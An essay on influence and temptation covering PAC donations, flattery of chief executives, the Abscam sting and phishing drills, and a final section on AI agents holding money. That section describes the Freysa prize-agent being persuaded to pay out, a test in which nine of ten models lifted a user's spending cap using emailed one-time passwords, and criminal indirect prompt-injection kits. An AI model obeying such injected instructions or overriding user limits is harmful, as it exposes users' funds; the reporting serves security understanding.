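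By 2018, roughly 95% of publicly traded US firms had never contributed to a political campaign. Very large firms are more active. Around 2000, about 60% of the Fortune 500, the country's biggest companies by revenue, had PACs. In *Fortune 500 PAC Contributions After Jan. 6*, Meli (2023) counted 337 Fortune 500 companies with PACs, or 67%, in the 2021–22 election cycle.

Legal limits do not explain the small sums. In 2000, a PAC could give a candidate $10,000 per two-year election cycle, but the average contribution was $1,700 and only 4% came close to the limit. Ansolabehere and colleagues calculate that if every active corporate, union and trade PAC had given the maximum to every member of Congress seeking re-election, these PACs would have given about 40 times as much as they did.

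### Why the total is so small

Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that most political giving is consumption, meaning that people donate because they care about a cause, enjoy taking part or have a friend who asks. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections. Their average contribution was $115, which is too little for a donor to expect a private subsidy in return.

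Campaign spending should grow with government budgets if donations are investments, and with people's incomes if they are consumption. Budgets and incomes have risen together nationally, so Ansolabehere and colleagues used 326 observations of elections for state governor between 1976 and 2000 to separate their effects. Within a state, a 1% rise in income per person went with a rise of about 1.2% in campaign spending per person. A 1% rise in state government spending went with a 0.09% fall in campaign spending, which is indistinguishable from no change, and the margin of error allows a true increase of up to about 0.5%. This is strong evidence that campaign spending does not grow in proportion to the government's budget, but it could still grow more slowly. A budget is also only a rough measure of what outsiders can gain from government.

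Organised interests may donate little because they can get little in return. A politician who can raise money from millions of individuals has little reason to risk votes for one PAC's contribution. In House races that the winner carried by 30 points or more, individuals provided 48% of the candidates' money and PACs 46%. In the closest races, where candidates needed the most money, individuals provided 60% and PACs 31%.

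Donors may instead be getting a bargain. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate that $192,000 in sugar industry contributions in 1985 preserved subsidies worth more than $5 billion over five years. Legislators who compete for a few donors' money would have to sell their support cheaply, much as Peru's opposition politicians did. But if such returns were common, other firms would rush to donate and bid up the price, and most firms have not.

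Influence may also leave little trace in donation records. Interest groups spent about $3 billion on professional lobbying in 1997 and 1998, ten times what they gave through PACs, though this is still tiny compared with a federal budget of about $2 trillion a year. Threats may cost nothing. Suppose an industry group tells a legislator that it will finance a challenger if a certain bill passes. If the legislator believes this and blocks the bill, the group keeps its money and its influence doesn't appear in the donation records.

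*Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, tests the related idea that big donors provide help that the records miss. It identifies the 1,000 largest individual donors in each House election cycle from 2008 to 2018 and uses the deaths of 278 of these donors to study what happened to candidates afterward. The timing of the deaths had nothing to do with a candidate's prospects, so they come closer to an experiment than donors' decisions to stop giving would.

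Each donor's death reduced a candidate's chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points, and the effect was far larger in close races. Yet the dead donor's direct contributions had usually been small, and larger contributions did not predict a larger drop in the chance of winning. Other top donors gave less after the death, and interest groups spent about $8,700 less on advertisements for the candidate. Sitting members of Congress also received about 20% fewer invitations to events on trips paid for by private groups.

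These results favour unobserved support over the other explanations. If donations were only consumption, a donor's death should hardly matter to the candidate, and if donors got their influence through threats, it might even help. But Battaglini and colleagues do not rule out either explanation, and their evidence concerns wealthy individuals more than companies. They also do not claim that hidden support raises total spending to the value of what is at stake. According to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats on track to lose their dark money 'security blanket'* (2026), about $280 million in untraceable funds reached federal political committees in the year to December 2025. This is only some of the hidden money, but it is not enough to close a gap of hundreds of billions of dollars.

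PACs thus choose recipients largely by their authority, but the total they give does not match the stakes. Both can be true if different things determine the size of a PAC's budget and how its staff divide it. A company's managers decide how much to give to its PAC, perhaps according to their income and interest in politics. The staff then choose the recipients, and they have good reason to pick legislators who can advance or block a bill. If this is right, giving a committee power over another valuable industry would mostly redirect donations to its members and add much less to the total.

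### Access and decisions

Donations do seem to help donors get access to senior policymakers. Battaglini and colleagues describe an experiment by Kalla and Broockman in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told a random subset that the attendees were donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often in the offices that were told.

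It is much harder to show that donations change votes. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 articles on PAC money and votes in Congress, and in about three-quarters of the tests the money had no clear effect or the opposite of the expected one. In their own analysis of House votes from 1978 to 1994, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs changed a member's rating from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, by at most 2 points out of 100, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed it by more than 30. When they compared each member only with their own record in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

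Studies of votes may overlook some of the influence of donations, however. Fouirnaies points out that they cover only bills that reached a vote, so they would miss any bill a chair had quietly stopped. Powell told Salon (2016) that money usually works in "more subtle, less visible ways" than an exchange of cash for votes. This is plausible and would explain why donors favour chairs, but the donation studies show what donors hope for, not what chairs do in return.

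The value of access to a legislator also depends on the other legislators. *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections* (Awad and Minaudier, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which access is a chance to give one legislator information in private. In the model, access is worth only what it adds to what an interest group could achieve by making its case publicly. A member with no special powers can be worth courting if colleagues trust that member's endorsement, and two equally powerful members can attract different sums because their colleagues differ. Donations are therefore a good but inexact guide to authority.

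Ansolabehere and colleagues cite one study that does connect lobbying with an outcome. It examined universities that lobbied for earmarks, sums that Congress sets aside for named projects. Lobbying brought in more of this money for universities whose representative sat on the House Appropriations Committee, which writes the spending bills.

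## Flattery of chief executives

Flattery costs almost nothing and usually leaves no record, unlike donations, which American candidates have to report. In *The Prince*, a handbook for rulers from the early 16th century, Niccolò Machiavelli warned that courts are full of flatterers and that rulers fall for them because people think too well of themselves. He argued that a ruler's only defence is to let people know that the truth doesn't offend him, but that a ruler who lets everyone tell him the truth loses their respect.

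Machiavelli's solution to flattery was for the ruler to choose a few wise advisers and let only them speak freely, and only when asked. He said the ruler should question them about everything, listen patiently and then make up his own mind. His cautionary example was the Emperor Maximilian, who told nobody his plans, met objections only when he began to carry them out, and then gave way. Machiavelli also thought his remedy was limited, because a ruler with poor judgement can't tell which advisers are serving themselves.

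### Who gets flattered

Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, measured how much flattery the heads of American companies receive. In January 2001 they sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,350 randomly chosen public companies with sales above $100 million, and 572 replied. They also wrote to 7,683 people who could flatter those 572, and 3,135 answered. These were outside directors (board members who are not company employees) and senior managers who had recently dealt with the chief executive. Only a small share were the chief executive's own subordinates. The main analysis covers 451 chief executives, mostly because it excludes those who left within three years.

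Colleagues reported in the questionnaire that in the past year they had, on average, given 3.6 compliments that exaggerated the chief executive's insight on a strategic issue, and had agreed 3.3 times with a view on strategy that they did not fully share. There were about 13 potential flatterers for each chief executive who replied, so if those who did not answer the survey behaved like those who did, a typical chief executive heard an exaggerated compliment about strategy almost once a week.

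Park and colleagues also asked the chief executives how often particular colleagues had complimented them, and their answers closely matched what those colleagues had reported. Faulty memory is therefore unlikely to explain the results. The match also suggests that few of the compliments were wholly sincere, because the chief executives counted all compliments while their colleagues counted only exaggerated ones.

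Park and coauthors found that chief executives with higher social status received more flattery. They measured status by combining seats on company and charity boards, the standing of those companies, elite education and membership of exclusive clubs. The correlation between status and flattery was 0.31, so status accounts for about a tenth of the variation in flattery. The link was stronger when the chief executive's colleagues had low status themselves and therefore more to gain. Earlier research by Westphal and Stern had found that flattering a chief executive made a manager or director much more likely to be recommended for a seat on another company's board.

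The size of the chief executive's company was almost uncorrelated with flattery (0.03). The head of a larger company controls more money and jobs, but most of the potential flatterers did not work for the chief executive's company. Its size mattered much less to them than whether the chief executive was well connected enough to help them get a board seat. Flattery seems to depend on what a decision-maker can do for the particular flatterer. The survey did not measure the dollar value of these favours, so it cannot show whether flattery grows in proportion to their value.

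### From flattery to dismissal

Park and colleagues then tested whether flattery harms the person who receives it. Chief executives rated their strategic judgement and leadership against those of other chief executives, on a scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". Their own colleagues rated them on the same scale, and the researchers used the gap between the two ratings to measure overconfidence. Chief executives who received more flattery had larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.24. Their colleagues rated them about the same as those who received less flattery, so the larger gaps came from higher self-ratings.

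Park and colleagues then tracked how much each company changed its debt, mix of businesses and spending on things like advertising, research and equipment over the following two years. Poor results usually prompt such strategic changes, but overconfident chief executives made fewer of them when their companies were doing badly. Companies that changed less went on to perform worse, which made the chief executive's dismissal more likely.

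At companies with relatively poor results, an increase in flattery of one standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) raised the chief executive's risk of dismissal by 64% through this chain of effects, which would turn a 10% risk into about 16%. The evidence for the whole chain is weaker than for its separate links. Chance alone would produce a result that strong about one time in 40.

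Chief executives may not discount praise even when it comes from people who want something. According to research that Park and colleagues cite, people who readily recognise flattery of others are less suspicious when they are its target, and flattery can have some effect even on those who doubt its sincerity. The facts also rarely contradict the praise, because a company's results depend on much besides its chief executive. One manager told the researchers about praising a chief executive for leading a company through a difficult period. The manager did not mention to the chief executive that conditions were improving across the industry at the time.

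Park and colleagues found no link between how much chief executives were flattered and how many negative reports their colleagues gave them about performance, competitors and other matters. Flattered chief executives apparently knew about the problems but misjudged what they meant. Park and colleagues suggest that these executives blamed the economy or their subordinates instead of their own strategy, but did not measure this directly.

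A survey like this cannot establish that flattery caused the harm, because nobody assigned flattery at random. Vain chief executives may both attract flatterers and resist change. The results held when Park and colleagues adjusted for a measure of narcissism and, with 313 chief executives, for overconfidence in the previous year. These adjustments help, but some other trait could still be responsible.

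The published correlations were 0.24 between flattery and overconfidence and −0.26 between overconfidence and strategic change. If flattery discouraged change only by making chief executives overconfident, its correlation with change should be about 0.24 × −0.26, or −0.06, but it was −0.29. Imprecise measurement of overconfidence may explain some of the difference, but flattery is probably linked to inaction for other reasons too. For instance, colleagues who praise a strategy may be reluctant to press for a new one.

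### Yes-men without vanity

A boss can lose honest advice without being vain. The economist Canice Prendergast argues this in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), using a mathematical model of a company that wants its employees to work hard but has to rely on a supervisor's judgement of how well they do. If their reports are judged against the supervisor's own opinion, employees gain by reporting what the supervisor already believes.

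In a hypothetical example, a boss must decide whether to launch a product that is equally likely to succeed or fail. The boss's first impression is right 70% of the time. A subordinate who investigates will be right 80% of the time, and one who doesn't can only guess. The boss cannot see how hard the subordinate works, so the boss pays a $10,000 bonus if the subordinate's report matches the boss's first impression.

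| What the subordinate does | Chance of the bonus | Chance the report is right |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Investigates and reports honestly | 62% | 80% |
| Finds out the boss's view and repeats it | 100% | 70% |

The 62% is the chance that both are right (0.8 × 0.7) plus the chance that both are wrong (0.2 × 0.3). The bonus works as intended as long as the boss's view stays secret. Investigating brings in $1,200 more on average than guessing, so a subordinate will do it if the effort costs less than that. Once the subordinate knows the boss's view, repeating it brings in another $3,800 on average and takes no work. If even a hint lets the subordinate guess the boss's view correctly more than 62% of the time, following the guess pays better than reporting a finding that contradicts it.

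The company then makes the right decision 70% of the time instead of 80%. The boss may also become too confident. When an honest investigator agrees with the boss, both are right 90% of the time (0.56 out of 0.62). A boss who mistakes a yes-man's agreement for an honest finding will feel 90% sure of a view that has only a 70% chance of being right. A boss who understands the incentive can avoid that mistake, but still won't learn what an investigation would have found.

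A fixed salary would remove an employee's reason to agree with the manager, but also the reason to investigate. Prendergast shows that a company may still do best to give up incentive pay in order to get honest reports. In the model, companies with this problem also centralise more decisions. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty.

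In the example, the boss could pay the bonus when events prove the report right. An honest investigator would then earn it 80% of the time and a yes-man 70%. But if a pessimistic report leads the company to cancel the product, nobody will find out whether it would have failed. Machiavelli's advice also helps, since a ruler who asks questions before reaching conclusions gives advisers fewer opinions to repeat.

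### The costs of flattery

Bosses who reward flatterers can lose the respect of other people. Rogers, Sezer and Klein tested this in *Too Naïve to Lead* (2023), using seven main studies and six supplementary studies with a total of 4,612 participants. In one study, 802 employees imagined someone asking their own boss for help getting a promotion. They rated how naive the boss seemed, from 1 to 7, and how the boss's response would change their opinion of the boss's competence, from −3 to +3.

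| How the person asked | Naivety if the boss helped | Naivety if the boss refused | Competence if the boss helped | Competence if the boss refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattered the boss | 3.3 | 1.8 | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| Was the boss's nephew | 2.3 | 2.0 | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| Described strong qualifications | 2.3 | 2.4 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| Simply asked | 2.7 | 1.9 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

Employees thought favours for flatterers and for relatives were about equally unfair, but it was mainly helping a flatterer that made a boss seem naive. Even then, the boss scored below the middle of the naivety scale. The main effect on the boss's reputation for competence was missing the large gain that came from refusing.

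Two other studies used real tasks instead of imagined ones. In the laboratory study, participants who saw an experimenter give tips to a flattering rival were less willing to work with that experimenter again. In the online study, participants could sign up for up to ten more tasks with an evaluator. Those who had lost a possible promotion to a flatterer signed up for 6.9 on average, compared with 8.5 when the evaluator had turned the flatterer down. When the favour did not affect them, participants signed up for about eight whether or not the evaluator granted it.

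Bosses cannot easily avoid seeming naive by showing that they see through the flattery. In the last of the main studies, some participants imagined their boss remarking that the flatterer had ignored the boss before the boss's promotion. The remark helped only bosses who refused the favour, while those who granted it seemed about as naive as bosses who appeared to believe the praise.

The risk to a boss's reputation does not prevent the practice. Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 105 working professionals in Singapore, 69% of whom had seen a colleague flatter their boss. Of that group, 39% had seen the flatterer receive a favour. Private flattery carries less risk for the boss, and employees who think their boss is foolish have good reason not to say so.

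In *Those Closest Wield the Sharpest Knife*, Keeves, Westphal and McDonald (2017) used surveys of chief executives, other top managers and journalists, and found that managers who ingratiated themselves with the chief executive tended to resent that person. According to the Daily Herald's *Bosses, be warned*, the research surveyed more than 3,800 senior managers, and those who ingratiated themselves were also significantly more likely to admit criticising the chief executive to journalists. Westphal told the newspaper that people find ingratiation demeaning and blame someone else for their own behaviour.

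This resentment may discourage some people from flattering, but it does little to correct what the boss believes, because managers complain to reporters while continuing to praise the boss in person. The complaints may also be inaccurate. For example, a manager in Becker's Hospital Review's *Study* remarked that the board was "picking up the slack", but a resentful colleague might say that about a competent chief executive.

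### How flattery differs from a bribe

Flattery corrupts what a chief executive knows, so one who sincerely wants the best decision for the company may still get it wrong. Praise may have inflated their confidence, or subordinates may have kept their real findings to themselves. An official who takes a bribe, by contrast, usually knows which bid is better but chooses another because the bribe has corrupted their motives.

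Flattery is harder to refuse than a bribe. Someone who is offered money can turn it down and report it, but a compliment often comes with no request, and the person who hears it may not recognise it as pressure. A chief executive honest enough to refuse any bribe could therefore still be easy to influence with flattery. The flatterer also spends almost nothing and faces almost no expected penalty, so flattery can be worthwhile even when the stakes are small.

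## Testing people under temptation: the Abscam sting and phishing drills

Records of real pressure mostly leave out the people who resisted it. Montesinos kept receipts from those who took his money, and failed flattery goes unrecorded. A tester who makes the offers can count refusals as well as acceptances. In the United States, the FBI has tested politicians this way with fake bribes, and employers regularly test their staff with fake scam emails.

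### The sheikhs' representatives

In 1978 the FBI set up a sham company on Long Island, New York, called Abdul Enterprises. Its agents claimed to represent Arab sheikhs with money to invest. Melvin Weinberg, a convicted swindler who had received probation in return for his help, designed much of the scheme. The operation, code-named Abscam, began as a hunt for stolen art and securities. It moved on to politicians after it attracted Angelo Errichetti, the mayor of Camden, New Jersey, who boasted of his influence over casino licences.

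Judge George Pratt, who presided over several of the trials, recounts the sting in *United States v. Myers* (1981), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York. On a yacht in Florida in July 1979, an agent told Errichetti that the sheikhs might one day have to flee to the United States, and that money would be no problem if officials helped them stay. Errichetti and Howard Criden, a Philadelphia lawyer, set out to find members of Congress who would help. The sheikhs wanted private bills, proposed laws that each benefit a named person. Congressman Michael Myers explained to the agents that just introducing such a bill could keep someone in the country, so each member could sell help that didn't depend on anyone else's vote.

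Six members of the House of Representatives took cash, $50,000 in most cases, at meetings that the FBI secretly filmed. Senator Harrison Williams promised to obtain government contracts for a titanium mine in which he was to hold an interest. Senator Larry Pressler and Congressmen Edward Patten and John Murtha refused the money. Juries convicted Williams and the six House members who took cash. Four of the six received three-year prison sentences, while Errichetti and Criden got six years. Appeal courts upheld the convictions, except on one count against Congressman John Murphy.

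### Why Abscam gives no rate of corruption

Nine members of Congress, not counting Williams, are known to have heard a cash offer, and six of them (67%) accepted. Williams turned down cash but went along with the mining deal. Including him, the FBI caught seven of the 535 members, or 1.3%. Neither figure measures how many members would have taken a bribe. The 1.3% is a minimum, because most members never received an offer, and the 67% describes people whom middlemen had picked as likely to accept.

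The agents set no criteria for choosing targets and turned nobody away. Weinberg said they had put out a honey pot "and the flies came". The middlemen chose the targets, and they had a strong reason to choose people who would say yes, because they kept much of the money. Myers ended up with $15,000 of the $50,000 and Congressman Raymond Lederer with $5,000. Pratt notes that nobody knows how many members, if any, turned the middlemen down without ever meeting the agents.

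The middlemen's judgement wasn't always good, either. Patten and Pressler apparently came to their meetings without knowing that they would be offered a bribe. Eugene Ciuzio, who brought in Congressman Richard Kelly, told the agents that Kelly was already taking money and suggested that he and Kelly had a long history, though they had first met less than three months earlier.

The result could depend on how the agents made the offer, even for the same politician. Congressman Frank Thompson would have looked honest if the agents had stopped after the morning of 9 October 1979, when he told them, "I'm not looking for any money." That evening he came back with Criden, and when an agent pointed out a briefcase containing $50,000, he asked Criden to look after it for him. Judge Newman (1982), in *United States of America, Appellee, v. Michael O. Myers*, concluded that Thompson had objected only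 to taking the money in a way that might incriminate him.

Weinberg also had an interest in the outcome, since the FBI was paying him up to $3,000 a month. In June 1979 he coached Williams on how to boast to the sheikh about his power, and assured him that it was all talk. Prosecutors in New Jersey protested. An FBI agent later testified that Weinberg replied that there would be no cases without such prompting, but Weinberg denied saying this. Myers claimed at his trial that he too had been acting and never meant to help the sheikhs. The jury didn't believe him, and Newman held that taking a bribe is still bribery even if the official doesn't intend to keep his promise. Because the sheikhs did not exist, none of the politicians ever had to keep their promises, so Abscam showed who would take money but much less about whether the money would have changed what they did in office.

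### Entrapment and the size of the offer

In American federal law, entrapment means that government agents induced someone to commit a crime he was not already disposed to commit. Of the four congressmen in Newman's case, only Lederer used this defence at trial. The others denied taking bribes. The jury rejected Lederer's defence. He had responded readily, assuring the agents, "I'm not a Boy Scout," and Newman found this ample evidence against entrapment.

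In *United States v. Kelly* (1982), Judge William Bryant of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia focused on the offer made to Kelly and dismissed the charges after a jury had convicted him. Bryant reasoned that a test should use a temptation the person is likely to meet in ordinary life, and that agents should leave a target alone after a refusal. Otherwise, he argued, the government makes criminals of people who would not have committed a crime without its involvement.

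An appeal court reinstated the verdict in 1983, but MacKinnon and Ginsburg (1983) gave quite different reasons for doing so in *United States of America, Appellant, v. Richard Kelly*. MacKinnon saw little difference between Abscam and an ordinary operation in which police pose as buyers of stolen goods. He listed earlier cases to show that powerful officials attract large bribes, including a federal judge who took more than $188,000 during the Depression. He added that Kelly's acceptance was the best evidence that the offer was realistic. That argument is weak, because people would also accept offers far larger than any they would meet in real life.

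Ginsburg thought the offers to Kelly did appear to exceed real opportunities. She said she might have been attracted to a test like Bryant's if Supreme Court precedent had left her free to adopt one. But she doubted his rule about refusals, since a real briber who has already risked arrest by making one offer may well make another. The government also pointed out that under this rule, corrupt officials would learn to refuse the first offer every time.

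Pratt rejected any limit on the size of the bribe offered in a sting. He wrote that an official who takes money should be punished whatever the amount, and that in any case $50,000 was not an overpowering sum for a member of Congress. This is a reasonable view of guilt, but anyone who wants to predict behaviour still has difficulty choosing how much to offer. If testers may offer only what an official is likely to meet today, they learn little about how that person would respond if promoted to a post that attracts bribes a hundred times larger. If they offer the larger sum now, they may ruin someone who would never otherwise have been offered it.

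### Phishing drills at a hospital system

Employers can test people more often when the test is cheap and failing it does little harm. In phishing, attackers send deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords or open malicious links. Many employers send harmless imitations to their own staff, and those who click usually see a page of advice on spotting phishing.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed such drills at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian medical centre, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Between January and October 2023, the centre sent 19,789 employees one fake email a month for eight months, using ten different emails in all. It randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

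Training reduced the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. One reason for the small effect is that employees left more than half of the training pages within ten seconds. The content of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. An employer could therefore make its staff look much safer or much more gullible by choosing different emails. An earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), ran drills for 15 months with more than 14,000 employees of another organisation and found that training could even make people more likely to fall for the next phishing email.

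In the first month of the hospital drills, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who clicked for the first time on the eighth email. The formula for repeated attempts also gives 56% if each employee has an independent 9.7% chance of clicking on each of eight emails, but this is a coincidence, because later emails were more tempting on average. The click rate across all the emails works out at 12.7%, and the table compares the formula's predictions at that rate with the actual results.

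| Emails failed | Predicted share of staff | Actual share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 66% | 56% |
| At least two | 27% | 25.9% |
| At least three | 7.0% | 9.8% |
| At least four | 1.2% | 3.5% |

The predictions are for people who received all eight emails. Employees received about seven and a half on average, and adjusting for this would lower each prediction by up to three points. With or without that adjustment, fewer people clicked at least once than predicted, but more clicked three or four times. We would expect this if some employees are much easier to fool than others, as is true of the targets in tests of AI systems.

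*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) warns that data on repeat clickers mix lasting differences in vulnerability with changes in behaviour. Someone who clicks in March and again in June may always have been easy to fool, or may have learned the wrong lesson from the training in between.

### Why people are hard to test repeatedly

Eight emails are enough to compare large groups but show little about any one employee. Someone who clicks on 31% of such emails would still click on none of the eight about one time in 20. Distinguishing that person from a careful colleague would take many more emails, and each one might change how both of them behave.

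After an employee clicks on a fake email and reads a warning, researchers can't return that person to their earlier state and try a different email. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups, which let them estimate the average effect of training, but not how a particular person would have responded to a different email on the same day. Organisers of large red-teaming contests can make that comparison for a single AI agent by running it thousands of times from the same starting point.

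Testing politicians is also expensive. Abscam needed a yacht, a Washington townhouse and more than a year of work to record the responses of about ten members of Congress. The cover story also became less convincing over time. By late 1979, people had noticed that the supposedly rich sheikhs had produced little cash except the bribes. In January 1980, Murphy asked for a private investigator to look into the company, saying that its people were either phonies or government agents. After newspapers reported the operation the next month, any politician who met a generous sheikh would have had good reason to be suspicious.

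Suspicion makes the results harder to interpret. A politician who refuses a bribe out of honesty and one who refuses because it looks like a trap appear the same on film, but only the first would refuse an offer that seemed safe. Drills have a similar problem. Staff at UC San Diego Health knew that the drills took place, though not when, and the centre had assured them that the results would not affect their jobs. The security team also set the email filter to let the fake messages through, which removed one of the staff's usual protections. However, the drills did not include an attacker who could study one employee and write an email for that person alone.

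### Stings as a deterrent

A sting can be useful even if it measures nothing. Pratt argued that the government needs operations like Abscam partly to deter other officials, since bribery rarely has a victim who will report it. Officials who know that any offer might be a test have a reason to refuse them all.

Suppose that an official values bribes at face value and considers the loss of freedom, income and reputation from a conviction as bad as losing $1 million. Ignoring other ways of getting caught, a $50,000 bribe is worth taking only if the chance that it is a sting is below about 5%, so the FBI could deter the official without testing many people. But a $5 million bribe is worth taking unless the chance of a sting is above 83%. Deterrence therefore weakens as bribes get larger, unless the FBI also makes enormous offers, which are the most open to the charge of entrapment.

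Officials can also protect themselves by dealing only with people they trust, but a bribe suggested by a colleague may not seem like a police operation. Thompson told Murtha about the money while they were on the House floor. The people whom Criden brought in went ahead even though they feared a trap. In a recorded call in October 1979, he told Weinberg that they were all nervous and thought it might be "a set up". Abscam's publicity did not deter everyone either. An FBI sting in California from 1986 to 1988 led to the convictions of 12 public officials, and another that began in South Carolina in 1989 led to the arrests of 17 state legislators. These cases don't show how many officials were deterred.

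Phishing drills offer some evidence that the possibility of a test can change behaviour. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up to the 15-month experiment, employees who received only an email warning that failing future drills would have consequences did as well as those who received training. But training helped only a little, and the study also found that drills could leave employees overconfident.

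## AI agents that can pay: a prize-guarding chatbot and later fraud attempts

Stings reveal little about any one official, partly because an official who has heard one suspicious offer will treat the next one differently. An AI agent can receive hundreds of offers from strangers who know they are taking part in a test, and software can record them all. On 22 November 2024, the developers of an AI agent called Freysa gave it control of a pool of ether, a cryptocurrency, and invited the public to persuade it to give the money away.

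### The game

The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that Freysa's developers instructed it never to release the prize money, whatever anyone told it. The first message to the agent cost $10, and each later one cost about 0.78% more than the one before, up to $4,500. 70% of every fee went into the prize pool. Some players posed as security auditors, and one argued that releasing the money would build trust between humans and AI. The 482nd message misled the agent about what one of its own actions did, and the agent paid out the whole pool, worth $47,316. By then 195 people had taken part.

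One of the 482 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.2%, and it took all the money the agent held. Because there was only one agent, the success rate per target was 100%. Someone who had watched the agent refuse the first 481 attempts could easily have concluded that the money was safe.

### What a message was worth

Nobody punished failed attempts, so an outsider only needed the chance of success times the prize to exceed the fee (p × V > c). The last message cost $449.22, according to The Block's *Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans*. That is 0.95% of the prize, so a message was worth sending if its chance of working was above roughly 1%. Willison's *0xfreysa/agent* gives slightly lower figures for both the fee and the prize, which barely change the result.

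A fee that rises more than fortyfold sounds like a strong deterrent. If the developers had fixed the prize at $1,000, it would have been one, because the chance of success that a player needed would have climbed from 1% for the first message to 42% for the last. But the fees also fed the prize. Once the game had run for a while, the fee and the pool were both growing by about 0.78% per message. The pool grew by 70% of each fee, so

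0.7 × fee ≈ 0.0078 × pool

and the fee settled at about 1.1% of the pool. The table works this out from the published rules, on the assumption that the pool started empty.

| Message | Fee | Pool, from fees alone | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | $15 | $426 | 3.4% |
| 100th | $22 | $1,050 | 2.0% |
| 200th | $47 | $3,350 | 1.4% |
| 300th | $102 | $8,330 | 1.2% |
| 400th | $222 | $19,200 | 1.2% |
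| 482nd | $420 | $37,100 | 1.1% |

The real pool ended about $10,000 larger than the rules alone would produce. Some money may have been in it from the start, and ether may have gained value during the game. If the whole $10,000 was there from the start, early messages were much better value than the table shows, and the chance of winning that a player needed to break even rose from 0.1% to 0.9%. In either case, that chance stayed below 1.5% from the 200th message onward, while the fee rose about ninefold. If the game had reached the $4,500 fee ceiling, at around the 788th message, the prize would have kept growing while the fee stayed the same, so each attempt would have been more attractive than the last.

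The developers cut the maximum fee to $20 for a second game because, according to The Block, the costs of the first had scared many people away. Someone with a 1% chance of winning $47,316 will lose the $449 fee 99 times out of 100, and many people can't afford that even when the odds are in their favour. For most players, the odds were also unfavourable. If the last message had only an average chance of winning, one in 482, it would have been worth only $98. High fees therefore probably drove away casual players first and left those with money to lose or a good idea, who are the ones an owner should worry about most.

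It is not possible to tell from Freysa whether larger stakes bring more pressure. Spending and the prize rose together almost perfectly, but the prize grew because people sent messages. In the Security Council studies, by contrast, countries received the extra aid after winning a seat. The number of messages is also an imperfect measure of the effort to persuade the agent, because some players may have paid just to be the last to write. The Block reports that Freysa's games generally had a fallback rule that gave a larger share of the pool to whoever had written last when time ran out.

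### From a game to ordinary deployments

Freysa's developers published its code and instructions, so players could plan an attack in detail before paying to attempt it. They also advertised the prize and promised it to whoever succeeded, so the payout wasn't theft. A company that uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers does none of this, and it can ban a user after a few strange messages, call the police, or require a person to approve large payments. Freysa's story also attracted attention because the agent lost. This one case is a poor basis for estimating how often payment agents fail, just as the people Abscam's middlemen chose are a poor basis for judging Congress.

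In other ways, the game seems easier for the agent than real work would be. Its rule was simple because it never had a good reason to pay anyone. An agent that handles invoices has to pay most of them and pick out the false ones, so it can't protect itself by always refusing. A message in the game could cost $449, whereas few companies charge strangers to email them. Secrecy may also protect real agents less than their owners hope, because instructions leak and attackers can learn a lot by trial and error. Willison, who is generally sceptical of challenges built around a hidden prompt, counted Freysa's openness in its favour.

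Although the first attack was already known, a player won the second game, worth $12,920, in a similar way, according to The Block. In the third game, the developers hid the agent's instructions at first and revealed them gradually over seven days. They also changed the task, so that players had to get the agent to declare its love within five messages. One player succeeded and won $20,843.

### Spending caps that an agent can raise

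A more ordinary defence is to limit what an agent can spend, much as employers cap the refunds a customer-service worker can grant. If an agent can reach an account holding $20,000 but may spend only $500, an attack that costs $20 is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 4%. Without the cap, a chance above 0.1% would be enough.

The spending cap only helps if the agent can't change it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes a test of ten frontier models, the most capable available, by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale University. Nine of the models got around the user's policies and lifted the cap when they had access to one-time passwords sent to the user's email. Such a password is supposed to prove that the user has agreed to a change, but it proves very little if the agent can read the email.

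This was a demonstration and involved no criminals. The nine-out-of-ten figure counts models rather than attempts, so the weakness is widespread, but the figure doesn't measure how often any one model would fail. Still, the test used current models and a realistic setup, since people often want an assistant that can both read their email and pay for things. A fairly clear remedy is for the bank to send the password to a device that the agent can't read, though this would interrupt the user.

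CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have already detected personal AI agents operating in customers' accounts. A customer who lets an agent log in as them may give it authority over the whole balance, even if they intended a lower limit.

### What criminals are trying

Criminals have begun to prepare for such agents. *Notes from Underground*, by the security company Proofpoint, describes tools for indirect prompt injection sold in criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions for AI systems. Proofpoint calls the tools experimental and has not seen criminals use the technique regularly or on a large scale. The examples it shows are meant to steal files and passwords, which can lead to theft of money, rather than to make an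 agent pay.

Proofpoint suspects that criminals have been slow to switch from deceiving people because it still works so well. Microsoft (2026) observed one campaign that sent over a million emails, using a template probably written with AI. The emails impersonated chief executives and asked their accounts departments for payments of nearly $50,000. If one email in a million succeeded, the campaign would bring in about five cents per email, which may well exceed the cost of sending it. Criminals with a method this cheap have little reason to develop another until enough AI agents control enough money.

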